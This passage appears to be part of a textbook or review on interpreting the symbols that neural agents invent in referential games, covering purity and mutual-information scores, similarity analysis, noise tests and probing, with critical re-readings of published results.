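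An alternative is normalised mutual information, which divides the mutual information between symbols and categories by the average of their entropies (entropy measures how evenly items are spread over groups). In the example this is 0.13 bits divided by 1.28 bits, or 0.10. The division corrects the bias towards many groups only partly at best, although the textbook presents it as a fix because entropy also tends to grow with the number of groups. According to *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024), the normalised score still favours groupings with more groups, and random groupings do not all get the same score. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, found that the score's biases significantly affect which grouping algorithm looks best.

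Adjusted mutual information subtracts what shuffling would give:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(M), H(C)) − E[I])

Here I is the mutual information between messages M and categories C, E[I] is its average over shuffles that keep the group sizes, and H is entropy. In the example, shuffling alone gives 0.08 of the 0.13 bits, which leaves an adjusted score of 0.03. The adjusted score is still biased towards more groups when the human categories are fixed, as *FastAMI* (2023) points out, so the number of symbols the agents used is worth knowing whichever score a study reports.

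### The game with 463 concepts

Lazaridou and colleagues applied the procedure to their game with 463 everyday concepts. An earlier psychological study had sorted the concepts into 20 broader categories, such as weapon and mammal, which the agents never received. The researchers found the symbol that the sender used most often for each target concept, then grouped the concepts by symbol. If the symbols had broad meanings, guns should share a symbol with bayonets but not with cows.

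In another version, the sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same kind of object. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The agents could then no longer rely on details of one photograph, such as its brightness. The "comparing" sender below compares the two images feature by feature.

| Pictures | Sender | Symbols used | Purity (%) | Points above chance, as printed | Chance level this implies (%) |
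|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Comparing, label scores as input | 58 | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Same | Comparing | 38 | 41 | 23 | 18 |
| Same | Comparing, 10 symbols available | 10 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| Same | Generic | 2 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Same | Generic, 10 symbols available | 2 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| Different | Comparing | 43 | 45 | 21 | 24 |
| Different | Comparing, 10 symbols available | 10 | 37 | 19 | 18 |
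| Different | Generic | 2 | 23 | 7 | 16 |
| Different | Generic, 10 symbols available | 3 | 28 | 12 | 16 |

When both agents saw the same pictures, the highest purity was 46%, which the paper reports as 27 points above chance. In every design, purity was higher than with shuffled symbols by more than luck would explain. A statistical summary of how the sender used its 58 symbols needed about 50 independent dimensions, so the symbols were not just synonyms for a few meanings.

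However, the printed margins for the two-symbol senders cannot be right. A purity of 21% over two groups means that the two majority categories together hold at least 21% of the concepts, so the larger one holds at least 10.5%. Purity is never lower than the share of the largest category, because the majority in each group is at least as big as that category's part of the group. Shuffled symbols would therefore also score at least 10.5%, so the margin could be at most 10.5 points, not 15.

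The most likely explanation is that for the same-picture game the column contains the chance levels themselves. Chance would then rise steadily with the number of symbols across both games, from about 15% with two symbols to 27% with 58, as expected. The 58-symbol sender would be 19 points above chance, which is still a clear effect, but the two-symbol senders would be only 4 to 6 points above it.

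The correction also changes the conclusion about the different-picture game. With the comparing sender, purity rose from 41% to 45%, but the printed margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21, which would mean the different-picture game had not really helped. The corrected margin rose from 18 points to 21, and it rose in the other three designs too. This supports what Lazaridou and colleagues concluded from the raw purities, though the gains are small and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs.

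### When the symbol depends on the other picture

Based on their own inspection, Lazaridou and colleagues describe the two-symbol code as a noisy division into living and non-living things. That division can't fully explain the code, because the pairs won 99% of rounds. If a sender chose between two symbols by looking only at the target, it would have used the same symbol for a random distractor at least half the time. The receiver would then have to guess, so the pair could win no more than about 75% of rounds.

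The sender must therefore have taken the distractor into account. A better translation might be "the more animal-like of the two", but a table that lists each concept under its most frequent symbol cannot show this. With ten symbols, a sender that ignored the distractor could win at most 95% of the time. The ten-symbol pairs won 100%, so their symbols have the same problem.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, studied the case where the sender does see only the target. They proved that when distractors are random and the receiver can learn any rule, success depends only on how often the sender uses each message. With one distractor, the best code minimises

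Σ_m P(m)²

which is the chance that two random images share a message. Nothing in the formula refers to what the images show. A sender that assigned images to equally large groups at random could play as well as one that grouped them by kind, provided the receiver learned the same groups.

In reconstruction, by contrast, the receiver has to redraw the target. Its best drawing is the average of all the images that share the message, so a code that groups unlike images together will do badly. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on both tasks with handwritten digits and measured how much the images within each group differed. The differences were about 64% smaller than with shuffled messages after training on reconstruction, and about 31% smaller after training to choose among 41 candidates. Purity for the digits was nearly perfect after reconstruction and much lower after the choosing game.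 However, the reconstruction agents used about 2,500 messages for 5,440 test images, or about two images per message, so their purity would mean little without the shuffled baseline.

The images grouped under each symbol in the choosing game were still more alike than chance would predict, though the reward did not require it. This is presumably because similar images produce similar activations in a network, which makes one message for both easier to learn than two unrelated ones. If so, above-chance purity in a referential game reflects how the network represents images at least as much as what the game rewards.

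Changing the game can have a much larger effect than it did for Lazaridou and colleagues. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, had senders describe a whole set of targets, such as several different red triangles, to a receiver that had to pick out every member. They treated each complete message as a single unit and calculated its adjusted mutual information with the concept:

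| Game | Coloured shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| One target, same pictures for both agents | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Set of targets, same pictures | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Set of targets, different pictures | 0.66 | 0.26 |

In the ordinary game, the sender's messages for different red triangles were very inconsistent. In the hardest game, it usually sent the same five-symbol string for all of them. The agents with the more readable messages also played worse, with accuracy on familiar shapes falling from 97% to 88%. The comparison is uneven for birds, because the "concept" was one bird's list of features in the ordinary game and the species in the other games. These agents learned to see while they played, but human concepts still entered the game because people had decided which images belonged together as targets.

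### Messages that share a beginning

When messages contain several symbols, a researcher can group images by part of the message. Havrylov and Titov did this for messages of up to five symbols. To avoid hand-picking images, they took a random photograph of an animal, recorded the sender's message, and drew random images whose messages began with the same one, two or three symbols.

The images whose messages began with symbol 5747 showed animals, and those whose messages began with 5747, 5747, 7125 showed a particular type of bear. This looks like a hierarchy in which each further symbol narrows the category. Images whose messages had 5747 in the third position shared no visible category. A dictionary with one entry for 5747 would therefore be wrong, because the symbol's meaning depends on its position and perhaps on the symbols before it. Havrylov and Titov report similar behaviour for food.

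They inspected only a small subset of messages and gave no purity score. Longer prefixes pick out smaller groups of images, and smaller groups are purer by chance. To show a hierarchy, purity would therefore have to rise faster with each added symbol than it does for shuffled messages in groups of the same sizes.

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont work in the opposite direction in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. Their algorithm starts with a human attribute, collects the messages for all images that have it, and looks for positions where the symbol never changes, then discards those that are constant across the whole data set. They tested it first on drawings of two shapes in some spatial relation. In one set of runs, seven of the ten positions were always the same, which left three to interpret. If both shapes were hollow circles, the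 first of the three was always 12. If both were filled but different, all three were 10, so the sender conveyed that the shapes were filled but not which was which.

The algorithm found no pattern for the spatial relation. These agents identified the target only 23.5% of the time. An averaging step had removed much of the information about position from their image features, so the sender may have had little spatial information to communicate.

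The agents succeeded about 95% of the time on photographs of people, animals and round objects, but their messages were harder to break down into meaningful parts. For one sender, a whole string of symbols corresponded to a single attribute value, such as "skateboarding", and the algorithm found no separate meaning for its parts. There was also negligible correlation between how similar two messages were and how many attributes their images shared.

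### Mistakes in naming a group

A group's clearest examples can easily mislead the person naming it. In the example with twenty objects, six of the ten items under symbol A are animals, and a page showing only those six would make "animal" look like a perfect translation. Selecting the examples at random, as Havrylov and Titov did, is a simple protection against this.

A name can also be too broad even when every image fits it. If a sender uses a symbol only for bears, the name "animal" fits every image in the group, but the symbol covers only a small part of the animals in the data. Purity does not penalise this, so a researcher has to measure what share of all the animal images trigger the symbol, as well as what share of the symbol's images are animals.

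Images that do not fit a symbol's apparent meaning deserve as much attention as those that do. At a purity of 46%, more than half of the concepts lie outside their symbol's majority category, so a dictionary that defined each symbol by that category would be wrong more often than right. Vanderplaetse and colleagues discarded any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a given combination of shapes, because they judged that it did not represent the sender's usual practice. This makes the patterns cleaner, but a sender might also have a good reason for a rare message that the list of attributes leaves out, such as the shapes lying close to the edge.

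The images that trigger a symbol may share something other than what a person notices first. *Extracting Symbolic Sequences from Visual Representations via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a network that learned to turn images into strings of symbols. Certain symbols often matched body parts in images of birds, while the symbols shared by images of ships frequently matched the background. Someone who saw a page of ships would probably label the symbol "ship" when "open water" was closer, and could check by testing whether empty seascapes trigger the same symbol. Even then, the sender might be responding to a patch of blue rather than to water. Researchers try to settle this kind of doubt by playing the game with random noise.

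### Categories that came with the vision network

The agents in most of these experiments relied on vision networks that had already been trained. Lazaridou and colleagues used one trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object named by people. When the sender's input was the network's final output, a list of 1,000 numbers giving its confidence in each name, purity was 46%. With the layer just below as input, it was 41%. The sender had no labels for its own symbols, but training on human labels had shaped both kinds of input.

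*Probing the Latent World* (2026) attaches a layer of discrete symbols to a frozen video network. It argues that because this layer has no categories or labels of its own, any systematic relationship between the symbols and the world must come from the network underneath. Agents in a game also have a reward, which can affect which distinctions they use, but the network must already make those distinctions.

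Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, trained seven different frozen networks to communicate with each other, and report some evidence that the shared protocol captured high-level features of objects. They also checked whether the agents' success was a simple by-product of the earlier training, and concluded that it was not. But this doesn't establish where the categories came from, since six of the seven networks had learned from human labels.

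The agents' vocabulary can depend heavily on their vision networks even when those networks learn from images without labels. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) had two agents with such networks agree on strings of symbols for photographs. Each agent accepted or rejected the other's proposals based on what it saw. When the two networks differed moderately, the agents shared fewer strings, but each string remained about as specific. When the networks differed strongly, the strings were fewer and coarser, and they fitted one agent's visual representations better than the other's.

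A network trained without labels can still pick up human categories. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of written words to two large networks trained only on images, without captions or labels. Both networks placed words with related meanings near each other, even after the researchers controlled for similar spelling, and both grouped brand names by industry. People choose what to photograph and what to write on signs and packaging, so a large collection of images already reflects many human categories.

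Shuffling the symbols does not help with this problem, since it removes the vision network's categories along with the agents' own. A more demanding baseline would be to cluster the vision network's outputs without the agents, using an ordinary algorithm and the same number of groups, and calculate the purity of those groups. If the agents' symbols scored no higher, there would be no reason to think the game produced the human categories in them.

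## Testing whether symbols stand for objects or for low-level image features

A symbol that seems to mean "animal" may depend on other features of the photographs, such as green backgrounds or soft textures. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) ran three relevant tests in *How agents see things*. They rebuilt the same-photograph and different-photograph games of Lazaridou and colleagues, using the sender that compares the two images and giving it 100 symbols, and trained 100 pairs of agents on each game.

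### Comparing similarity structures

An agent in these games receives a photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers from a vision network and converts it into a list of its own. The sender's and receiver's lists are not directly comparable, because the fifth number in one may have nothing to do with the fifth number in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by comparing which images each agent treats as alike. It comes from neuroscience, where, according to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), researchers use it to compare the brains of different people or species, and brains with neural networks. The version that Bouchacourt and Baroni used has four steps:

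1. Take a set of images and record each agent's list of numbers for every image.
2. Within one agent, calculate how similar the lists are for every pair of images.
3. Rank the pairs from most to least similar, separately for each agent.
4. Correlate the two rankings. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

The four photographs in this example show two dogs, a car and a cat. The first dog and the car are brightly lit, the second dog and the cat are dark, and both agents respond mainly to brightness.

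| Pair | Vision network | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog, second dog | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| First dog, cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second dog, cat | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cat, car | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| First dog, car | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Second dog, car | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The agents' numbers differ, but both rank the six pairs in the same order, so their RSA score with each other is 1. The sender's score with the vision network is −0.09.

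Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated the scores over 4,610 test photographs. They counted a pair of agents as successful if it earned at least 80% of the possible reward.

| Photographs and outcome | Pairs of agents | Sender with receiver | Sender with input | Receiver with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
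| Different, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The successful agents agreed almost perfectly with each other but only weakly with the input. The researchers had expected both agents to stay close to the input, since the vision network already separates kinds of object.

Photographs of the same concept were less alike in the sender's lists than in the input. If the drift came simply from the agents ignoring differences they never have to notice, such as those between one dog and another, these photographs should have become more alike. In the input, two photographs of the same concept were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair. In the sender's lists, this fell to 0.57 in the same-photograph game and 1.07 in the different-photograph game. In one of the most extreme cases, the similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that between a cabin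 in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

For broader classes, such as mammals and furniture, similarity within a class fell from 0.61 to 0.30 in the same-photograph game but rose to 0.75 in the different-photograph game. The different-photograph game may therefore have had some of the effect Lazaridou and colleagues intended, but at the level of broad classes rather than single concepts.

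High agreement between the agents is not suspicious on its own. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) reports agreement scores of 0.62 to 0.85 between agents that communicated successfully, and 0.15 between agents that failed. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) point out that two agents can agree either because both kept the input's structure or because both lost it. They found the same drift away from the input with three other vision networks.

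A low score with the input is more worrying, but it doesn't show that information about objects is gone. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that RSA can mislead when some features affect a representation more than others. An agent's lists might use large values for brightness and small ones for "animal". RSA would then mostly measure brightness, even if the sender chose its symbols based on whether the object was an animal. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that, in simple linear networks, RSA reliably shows whether two networks compute the same thing only when constraints on the networks force a unique pattern of similarities.

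### Playing with random noise

For their second test, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the numbers representing each photograph with random ones, which depict nothing, and had the agents play without further training. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
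| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents extracted no concept-level information and that the symbols depend on low-level properties of the two images.

In the third test, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of noise vectors and showed each pair to the sender twice, with a different member as the target each time. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. They take this as evidence that a symbol marks a comparison between the two inputs rather than naming a fixed kind of thing.

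The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A sender that ignored the distractor and used 100 symbols equally often would also change its symbol in 99% of swaps, because two random inputs rarely get the same symbol. With two symbols, such a sender could change its symbol in at most half of the swaps. Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same patterns for vocabularies from 2 to 1,000 symbols, but don't give separate figures for the swap. A more direct test would keep the target and change the distractor. Still, their conclusion is probably right, since the two-symbol pairs in the original game won far too many rounds to have ignored the distractor.

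But if the symbols do mark comparisons, success on noise is easier to explain and is weaker evidence about whether the symbols stand for concepts. Suppose the sender combines the 4,096 numbers into a score for how animal-like an image is, and symbol 7 means "the target has the higher score". Two random vectors almost never get the same score, so a receiver that scores them in nearly the same way as the sender can pick out the right one, and the two agents will do very well on noise. On photographs, symbol 7 would still mean "the more animal-like of the two".

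Success on noise therefore shows that a code can carry differences unrelated to objects, but not that the code carries no information about objects when the agents look at photographs. The table contains some evidence that it does carry such information. Agents trained on identical photographs scored 72% when the receiver saw different ones, so their messages must have conveyed something that photographs of the same concept tend to share, which could be the object or a typical background.

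An experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggests the same. During training, they penalized low RSA scores, both between the agents and between each agent and the input. This stopped the drift, so the agents kept much of the vision network's similarity structure, but they still performed above chance on noise. Kouwenhoven and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the communication remained artificial. It also means that success on noise doesn't reliably show whether the agents have lost the structure of the input.

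### Agents that learn to see while they play

The agents in those games depended on a vision network trained on human labels. The agents in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) instead started with untrained vision networks and learned both to see and to communicate from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They never received ImageNet's category labels. The sender saw only the target image and sent one of 2,048 symbols. The receiver then had to find the target among 127 distractors, so chance accuracy was 0.8%.

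In some runs, the researchers randomly cropped and resized each photograph during training, changed its colours and sometimes blurred it. They did this independently for the sender and the receiver, so the agents rarely saw exactly the same pixels. Separately, they varied whether the two agents had their own vision networks or shared one.

| Photographs altered in training | Vision networks | New photographs | New categories | Noise images |
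|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| No | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Yes | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Yes | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The agents did better on photographs without the alterations, but they could then also communicate about noise. The alterations reduced their success on noise to exactly chance level.

The 43.4% is more impressive than its gap from the older game's 95% suggests. A sender that sorted noise images into 64 equally large groups known to the receiver would win 43.3% of rounds against 127 distractors, but over 99% against one. The scores on photographs, 81.5% and 91.2%, are weaker evidence of what the symbols mean. A sender that perfectly named each photograph's ImageNet category would win about 94% of rounds, so either score is possible whether or not the symbols stand for categories.

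Two further tests, which used real photographs rather than noise, make a stronger case that the agents trained on unaltered photographs relied on low-level detail. When the researchers cropped and recoloured the test photographs, these agents' success fell from 91.2% to 1.9% for the pair with separate vision networks, and from 92.8% to 0.9% for the pair with a shared one. The agents trained on altered photographs still succeeded about 65% of the time. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to name ImageNet categories from the sender's vision network. It was right less than 5% of the time for the agents trained on unaltered photographs, compared with 59% and 60% for the others.

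### What the symbols matched

Dessì and colleagues did not treat failure on noise as proof of human-like meanings, so they also compared the symbols with ImageNet's categories. They used normalised mutual information and a measure they call WNsim, which scores how closely related the categories of two images with the same symbol are. WNsim is based on the number of steps between the categories in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Using one symbol for both cats and dogs therefore lowers the score less than using one for both cats and skyscrapers.

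The comparison method was SimCLR, a standard way to train a vision network to match altered copies of the same photograph, without labels or messages. An ordinary clustering algorithm sorted SimCLR's outputs into 2,048 groups.

| Source of the groups | Normalised mutual information | WNsim |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, unaltered photographs, separate networks | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Agents, unaltered photographs, shared network | No better than chance | No better than chance |
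| Agents, altered photographs, separate networks | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Agents, altered photographs, shared network | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| SimCLR, clustered | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Much of the 0.58 score comes from the number of symbols. Assigning 2,048 equally common symbols at random to 50,000 photographs, with 50 from each of 1,000 categories, already gives an average normalised score of about 0.51. The agents used their symbols somewhat unevenly, which lowers the chance level slightly. On the adjusted scale, where chance is zero, 0.58 corresponds to a score between about 0.1 and 0.2. The symbols therefore match ImageNet's categories only loosely, though the researchers' test against shuffled symbols confirmed that the match is better than chance.

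Agents can succeed on noise and still use symbols that carry information about objects. The agents in the first row scored 43.4% on noise, yet their symbols matched ImageNet's categories slightly but significantly better than chance.

The last row is close to the control that the original game lacked. The clusters, made without any agents, did as well as the best agents. Dessì and colleagues reasonably see this as a success for the agents, because only the clustering algorithm had the explicit task of forming coherent groups. But communication itself may have added little. Both systems learned to match altered copies of photographs, and that training could account for most of the similarity to human categories.

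To interpret symbols that didn't match a category, the researchers looked at random photographs for the nine most common symbols. Some had a clear theme that no single English word covers, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. One symbol went with objects that glow in the dark, and another with human artefacts with simple flat shapes. Two overlapped, with one apparently used for living things in grass and the other for mammals in grass. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per category, but a symbol most often covered only about ten, so the agents generally divided the photographs more finely than ImageNet does.

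These groupings helped the agents with unfamiliar objects. The researchers tested them on 80 categories absent from the training data, such as eucalyptus and drawer. The agents used the same symbols as before for birds in trees, glowing objects and flat artefacts in the new photographs. A dictionary that gave each symbol its nearest ImageNet category would have hidden this reuse.

However, a name like "dogs indoors" is only a guess based on a page of photographs. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) has the same difficulty with photographs of faces. It compares 38 symbols with labelled facial attributes and finds that the symbols capture broad groups of correlated properties, but notes that they may also encode background colour, head orientation or lighting, which the labels leave out.

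### When agents fail on noise

The noise test can also give different results for similar agents. Dessì and colleagues trained the older design, in which the sender compares images, on their own version of the game. It scored 0.8% on noise even without altered photographs, whereas Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents of the same design had scored 95%. Dessì and colleagues do not determine why.

One possible reason is where the noise enters. Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the agents random numbers directly, in place of a vision network's output. Dessì and colleagues passed images with random pixels through a vision network trained on photographs. Such a network may produce much the same output for all noise images. If so, the agents would have nothing to communicate about, and their failure would reveal little about their code. The agents also did poorly at the ordinary game, scoring 31.2% on photographs.

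The same doubt applies to a study by Mahaut and colleagues, who trained agents with seven frozen vision networks. All the pairs performed at chance on noise images, which the researchers take as a sign that the messages were not just about low-level features. But the agents could also tell apart photographs from the same category, for example by finding one magpie among 32. Pairs with identical vision networks succeeded 47% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Their messages therefore contained much more than the name of a category, and the noise test does not show what else they contained.

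Mahaut and colleagues also tested the agents with altered photographs. Turning the photographs grey, changing their colours or resizing them hurt the agents' performance much less than blurring them. The researchers note that people, too, can usually recognise an object after its colour changes but often can't after heavy blurring. This result fits a code that describes objects, but a code that describes fine textures would also survive colour changes better than blurring.

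The researchers also broke the messages, which were vectors of 64 numbers, into simpler features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each message from a small number of components. The ImageNet pictures closest to one feature all showed black dogs on white backgrounds, including different breeds and a drawing. In another collection of scenes, the closest matches contained no dogs but showed people in black clothing and killer whales, often against snow or other white surfaces. "Black dog" therefore described the feature well on ImageNet, but the feature seems to combine properties such as a dark object and a light background. The researchers could discover this only by testing the feature on a different set of photographs.

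### What pushes messages towards visual meaning

In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) asked which changes to the game would lead agents to communicate about objects. Their agents sent messages of up to five symbols about small photographs from ten classes, such as cars, and again faced 127 distractors. Mihai and Hare contrast messages about visible content with hashing, in which the sender calculates a short code from low-level detail that can identify the target perfectly without describing it.

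The receiver's ranking of all 128 candidates measures the difference. If a message means "car", the other cars should rank near the top. Images from the target's class would then have an average rank of 7.35, compared with about 60 for pure hashing. The table's rank column gives this average.

| Game | Vision network | Correct target | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trained on human labels, then frozen | 90% | 46.3 |
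| Ordinary | Random, never trained | 93% | 51.7 |
| Ordinary | Learned in the game | 94% | 57.1 |
| Each agent's copy cropped and recoloured | Trained on human labels, then frozen | 48% | 38.1 |
| Each agent's copy cropped and recoloured | Learned in the game | 72% | 42.4 |
| Sender also predicts rotation | Learned in the game | 72% | 42.9 |
| Both changes | Learned in the game | 53% | 37.2 |

When the agents learned to see only by playing the ordinary game, they came close to pure hashing. Adding random noise to the sender's image made almost no difference, with a rank of 57.3, and randomly rotating it helped only a little. Cropping and recolouring the two copies separately had a much larger effect, as in Dessì and colleagues' experiment. Presumably, a hash of exact pixel values fails when the agents see different pixels, while the object usually remains recognisable.

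Giving the sender a second task had a similar effect. It had to work out whether its image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which is easier for a network that can recognise what the image shows. Combining the two changes gave a rank of 37.2, the best without any human labels and slightly better than the rank of the network trained on labels with cropping. But this is less than halfway from a rank of 60 to one of 7.35, and the agents found the correct target only about half the time.

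What the agents can readily see also affects what they communicate about. In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) trained vision networks to treat objects of the same colour, size or shape as more alike. These biases affected the content of the messages. When the networks could change during the game, the agents' representations became more similar to each other and also better at capturing the attributes that the messages distinguished. The researchers kept training the networks to recognise objects during the game so that they would not lose that ability.

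The choice of distractors matters too. Ben Zion and colleagues tested a game with handwritten digits in which the distractors never showed the same digit as the target. Of the three games they compared, this one raised purity furthest above chance, though it requires human-labeled digits.

Mihai and Hare acknowledge that their rank is a crude measure. Even the random, untrained network scored 51.7, probably because low-level properties such as colour differ between classes. The measure also leaves much of each message unexplained. A message that named only the class would put the target among the receiver's top five choices about 36% of the time, but with both changes the agents achieved 92%. Mihai and Hare could not tell whether the extra information described the object, for example its colour, or was a hash that survives cropping. They suggest that finding out would require images with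 much finer labels, covering attributes as well as objects.

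## Probing messages for concepts that people already have

Researchers who group images by symbol have to guess afterwards what each group has in common. Probing starts with the concept instead. The researcher picks one in advance, such as "animal" or "red", and tests whether the messages reveal it:

1. Label every input according to whether it fits the concept.
2. Record the message that the trained sender produces for each input.
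3. Use part of this record to train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the message alone.
4. Measure how often the probe is right on the rest.
5. Compare this score with what a probe could achieve if the messages had nothing to do with the concept.

Only the probe learns anything here. The agents stay as they were.

### What to compare the score with

A probe's accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the most common label, which can be well above chance even when the labels look balanced. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained an aerial observer to use four symbols to guide a ground vehicle to a goal in one of four sectors. Each sector had a 25% chance of being the right one at the start of a round, but the most common sector made up 44.5% of the record, presumably because some rounds lasted longer and produced more messages.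 A decoder fitted to one pair's messages named the right sector 53.5% of the time, only 9 percentage points better than always guessing the most common sector.

Shuffling gives a more general baseline, as it does for purity. The researcher shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and tests it as before. When the probe also receives other information, its score without the messages matters too. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), one probe used the agents' messages and the items on offer to predict which proposal the agents would accept. The researchers also tested a probe that received the items, with zeros in place of the messages.

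The test has to use new examples, as *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) shows. In its experiment, a sender saw worked examples of a rule for changing a coloured grid and sent eight symbols to a receiver, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. As a check, Capone replaced the messages with random ones. On new examples, these predicted the right rule, out of 239 kinds, 0.3% of the time, about as often as guessing. But their normalised mutual information with the rules, calculated without setting any examples aside, was 1, the maximum. Almost all the random messages were different, so each one seemed to identify the rule it happened to be paired with.

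A low score can also result from a weak probe. For one of Capone's real codes, looking up identical messages found the right rule 22% of the time, while looking up the most similar message found it 42%. The sender rarely repeated a message exactly, but its messages for a given rule were similar.

A powerful probe can appear to find a concept that the sender doesn't have. Suppose a sender has a separate message for each animal and each tool. A probe could memorise which messages refer to mammals, but it could memorise any arbitrary grouping just as well, so its success wouldn't show that the sender has a category "mammal". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in a language model. They gave each word a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes on both the real and the random labels.

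| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real labels, but the larger one could learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents it as the way to tell whether a probe's success reflects the representation. For agent messages, another safeguard is to leave whole kinds of object out of the probe's training data. If a probe trained without any messages about horses still classifies horse messages as being about mammals, it can't have memorised the answer.

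### Information that the receiver ignores

Even with good controls, a probe shows only that a message contains information about a concept. The receiver may make no use of it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task, but a probe could still tell past from present 83% of the time, the same accuracy as for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks started with random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. Similarly, a sender with a pretrained vision network could pass on information that no agent needs.

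In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found that an agent's messages can reflect its next move without affecting the other agent. Two agents exchanged messages and then each chose a move, in games with payoffs that changed every round. In games with two moves, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next move was 0.20. It was the same when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training, so the figure didn't show that the agents were announcing their plans to each other. The messages reflected the moves because the agents chose both with mostly the same layers of the network. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.03.

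A researcher can test whether the receiver uses a message by changing only the message and watching whether the receiver acts differently. In the two-move games, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of cases.

Lowe and colleagues warn against blanking a message to test whether the receiver depends on it, because networks can fail on unfamiliar input even if the original message contained nothing useful. Replacing it with a message from another round is safer. When Capone swapped messages between rounds, the share of grid cells that the receiver got right fell from 0.81 to 0.36 for agents trained on reward alone. With random symbols it fell to 0.19, so random symbols would have exaggerated how much the receiver depended on the content.

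The swap cannot show that a symbol matches a human concept, because a receiver can depend completely on a symbol that matches none. In a small designed task in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), replacing the symbol changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average, and the paper notes that this does not show people can interpret the symbols. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that the numbers language models sent each other were associated with the receivers' decisions, but it likewise does not treat this as evidence of a code that anyone could decode.

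To show that the receiver uses a particular concept, the researcher should replace a message with one that differs in that concept and as little else as possible. If a probe finds colour in the messages, for example, the researcher can replace a message about a red triangle with one about a blue triangle. If the receiver uses colour, it should then choose the blue triangle, not a red square.

### Turning a message into its opposite

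Andreas and Klein did something close to this for the word "not". Their agents had to identify marked objects, and the researchers matched messages with human descriptions that pick out the same objects across many scenes. This gave them pairs of messages with opposite meanings, such as "red" and "not red".

The messages were vectors of 64 numbers, and the researchers fitted a single matrix N that minimises

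Σ ‖N f − f′‖²

where f is a message and f′ its opposite. If "red" were the vector (2, 1) and "not red" were (−2, −1), N would simply reverse the signs. For "and" and "or" they fitted a matrix M for each word, so that M f + M f′ would approximate the combined message.

The table shows how often the receiver's choices agreed with the human description, or with its logical combination. The figures in brackets are for the rival theory that a message just lists the marked objects.

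| Message | Single objects | Whole scenes | Every scene tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% (74%) | 63% (27%) | 35% (5%) |
| After the "not" transformation | 97% (50%) | 81% (12%) | 45% (3%) |
| After the "or" transformation | 92% (58%) | 54% (9%) | 19% (1%) |
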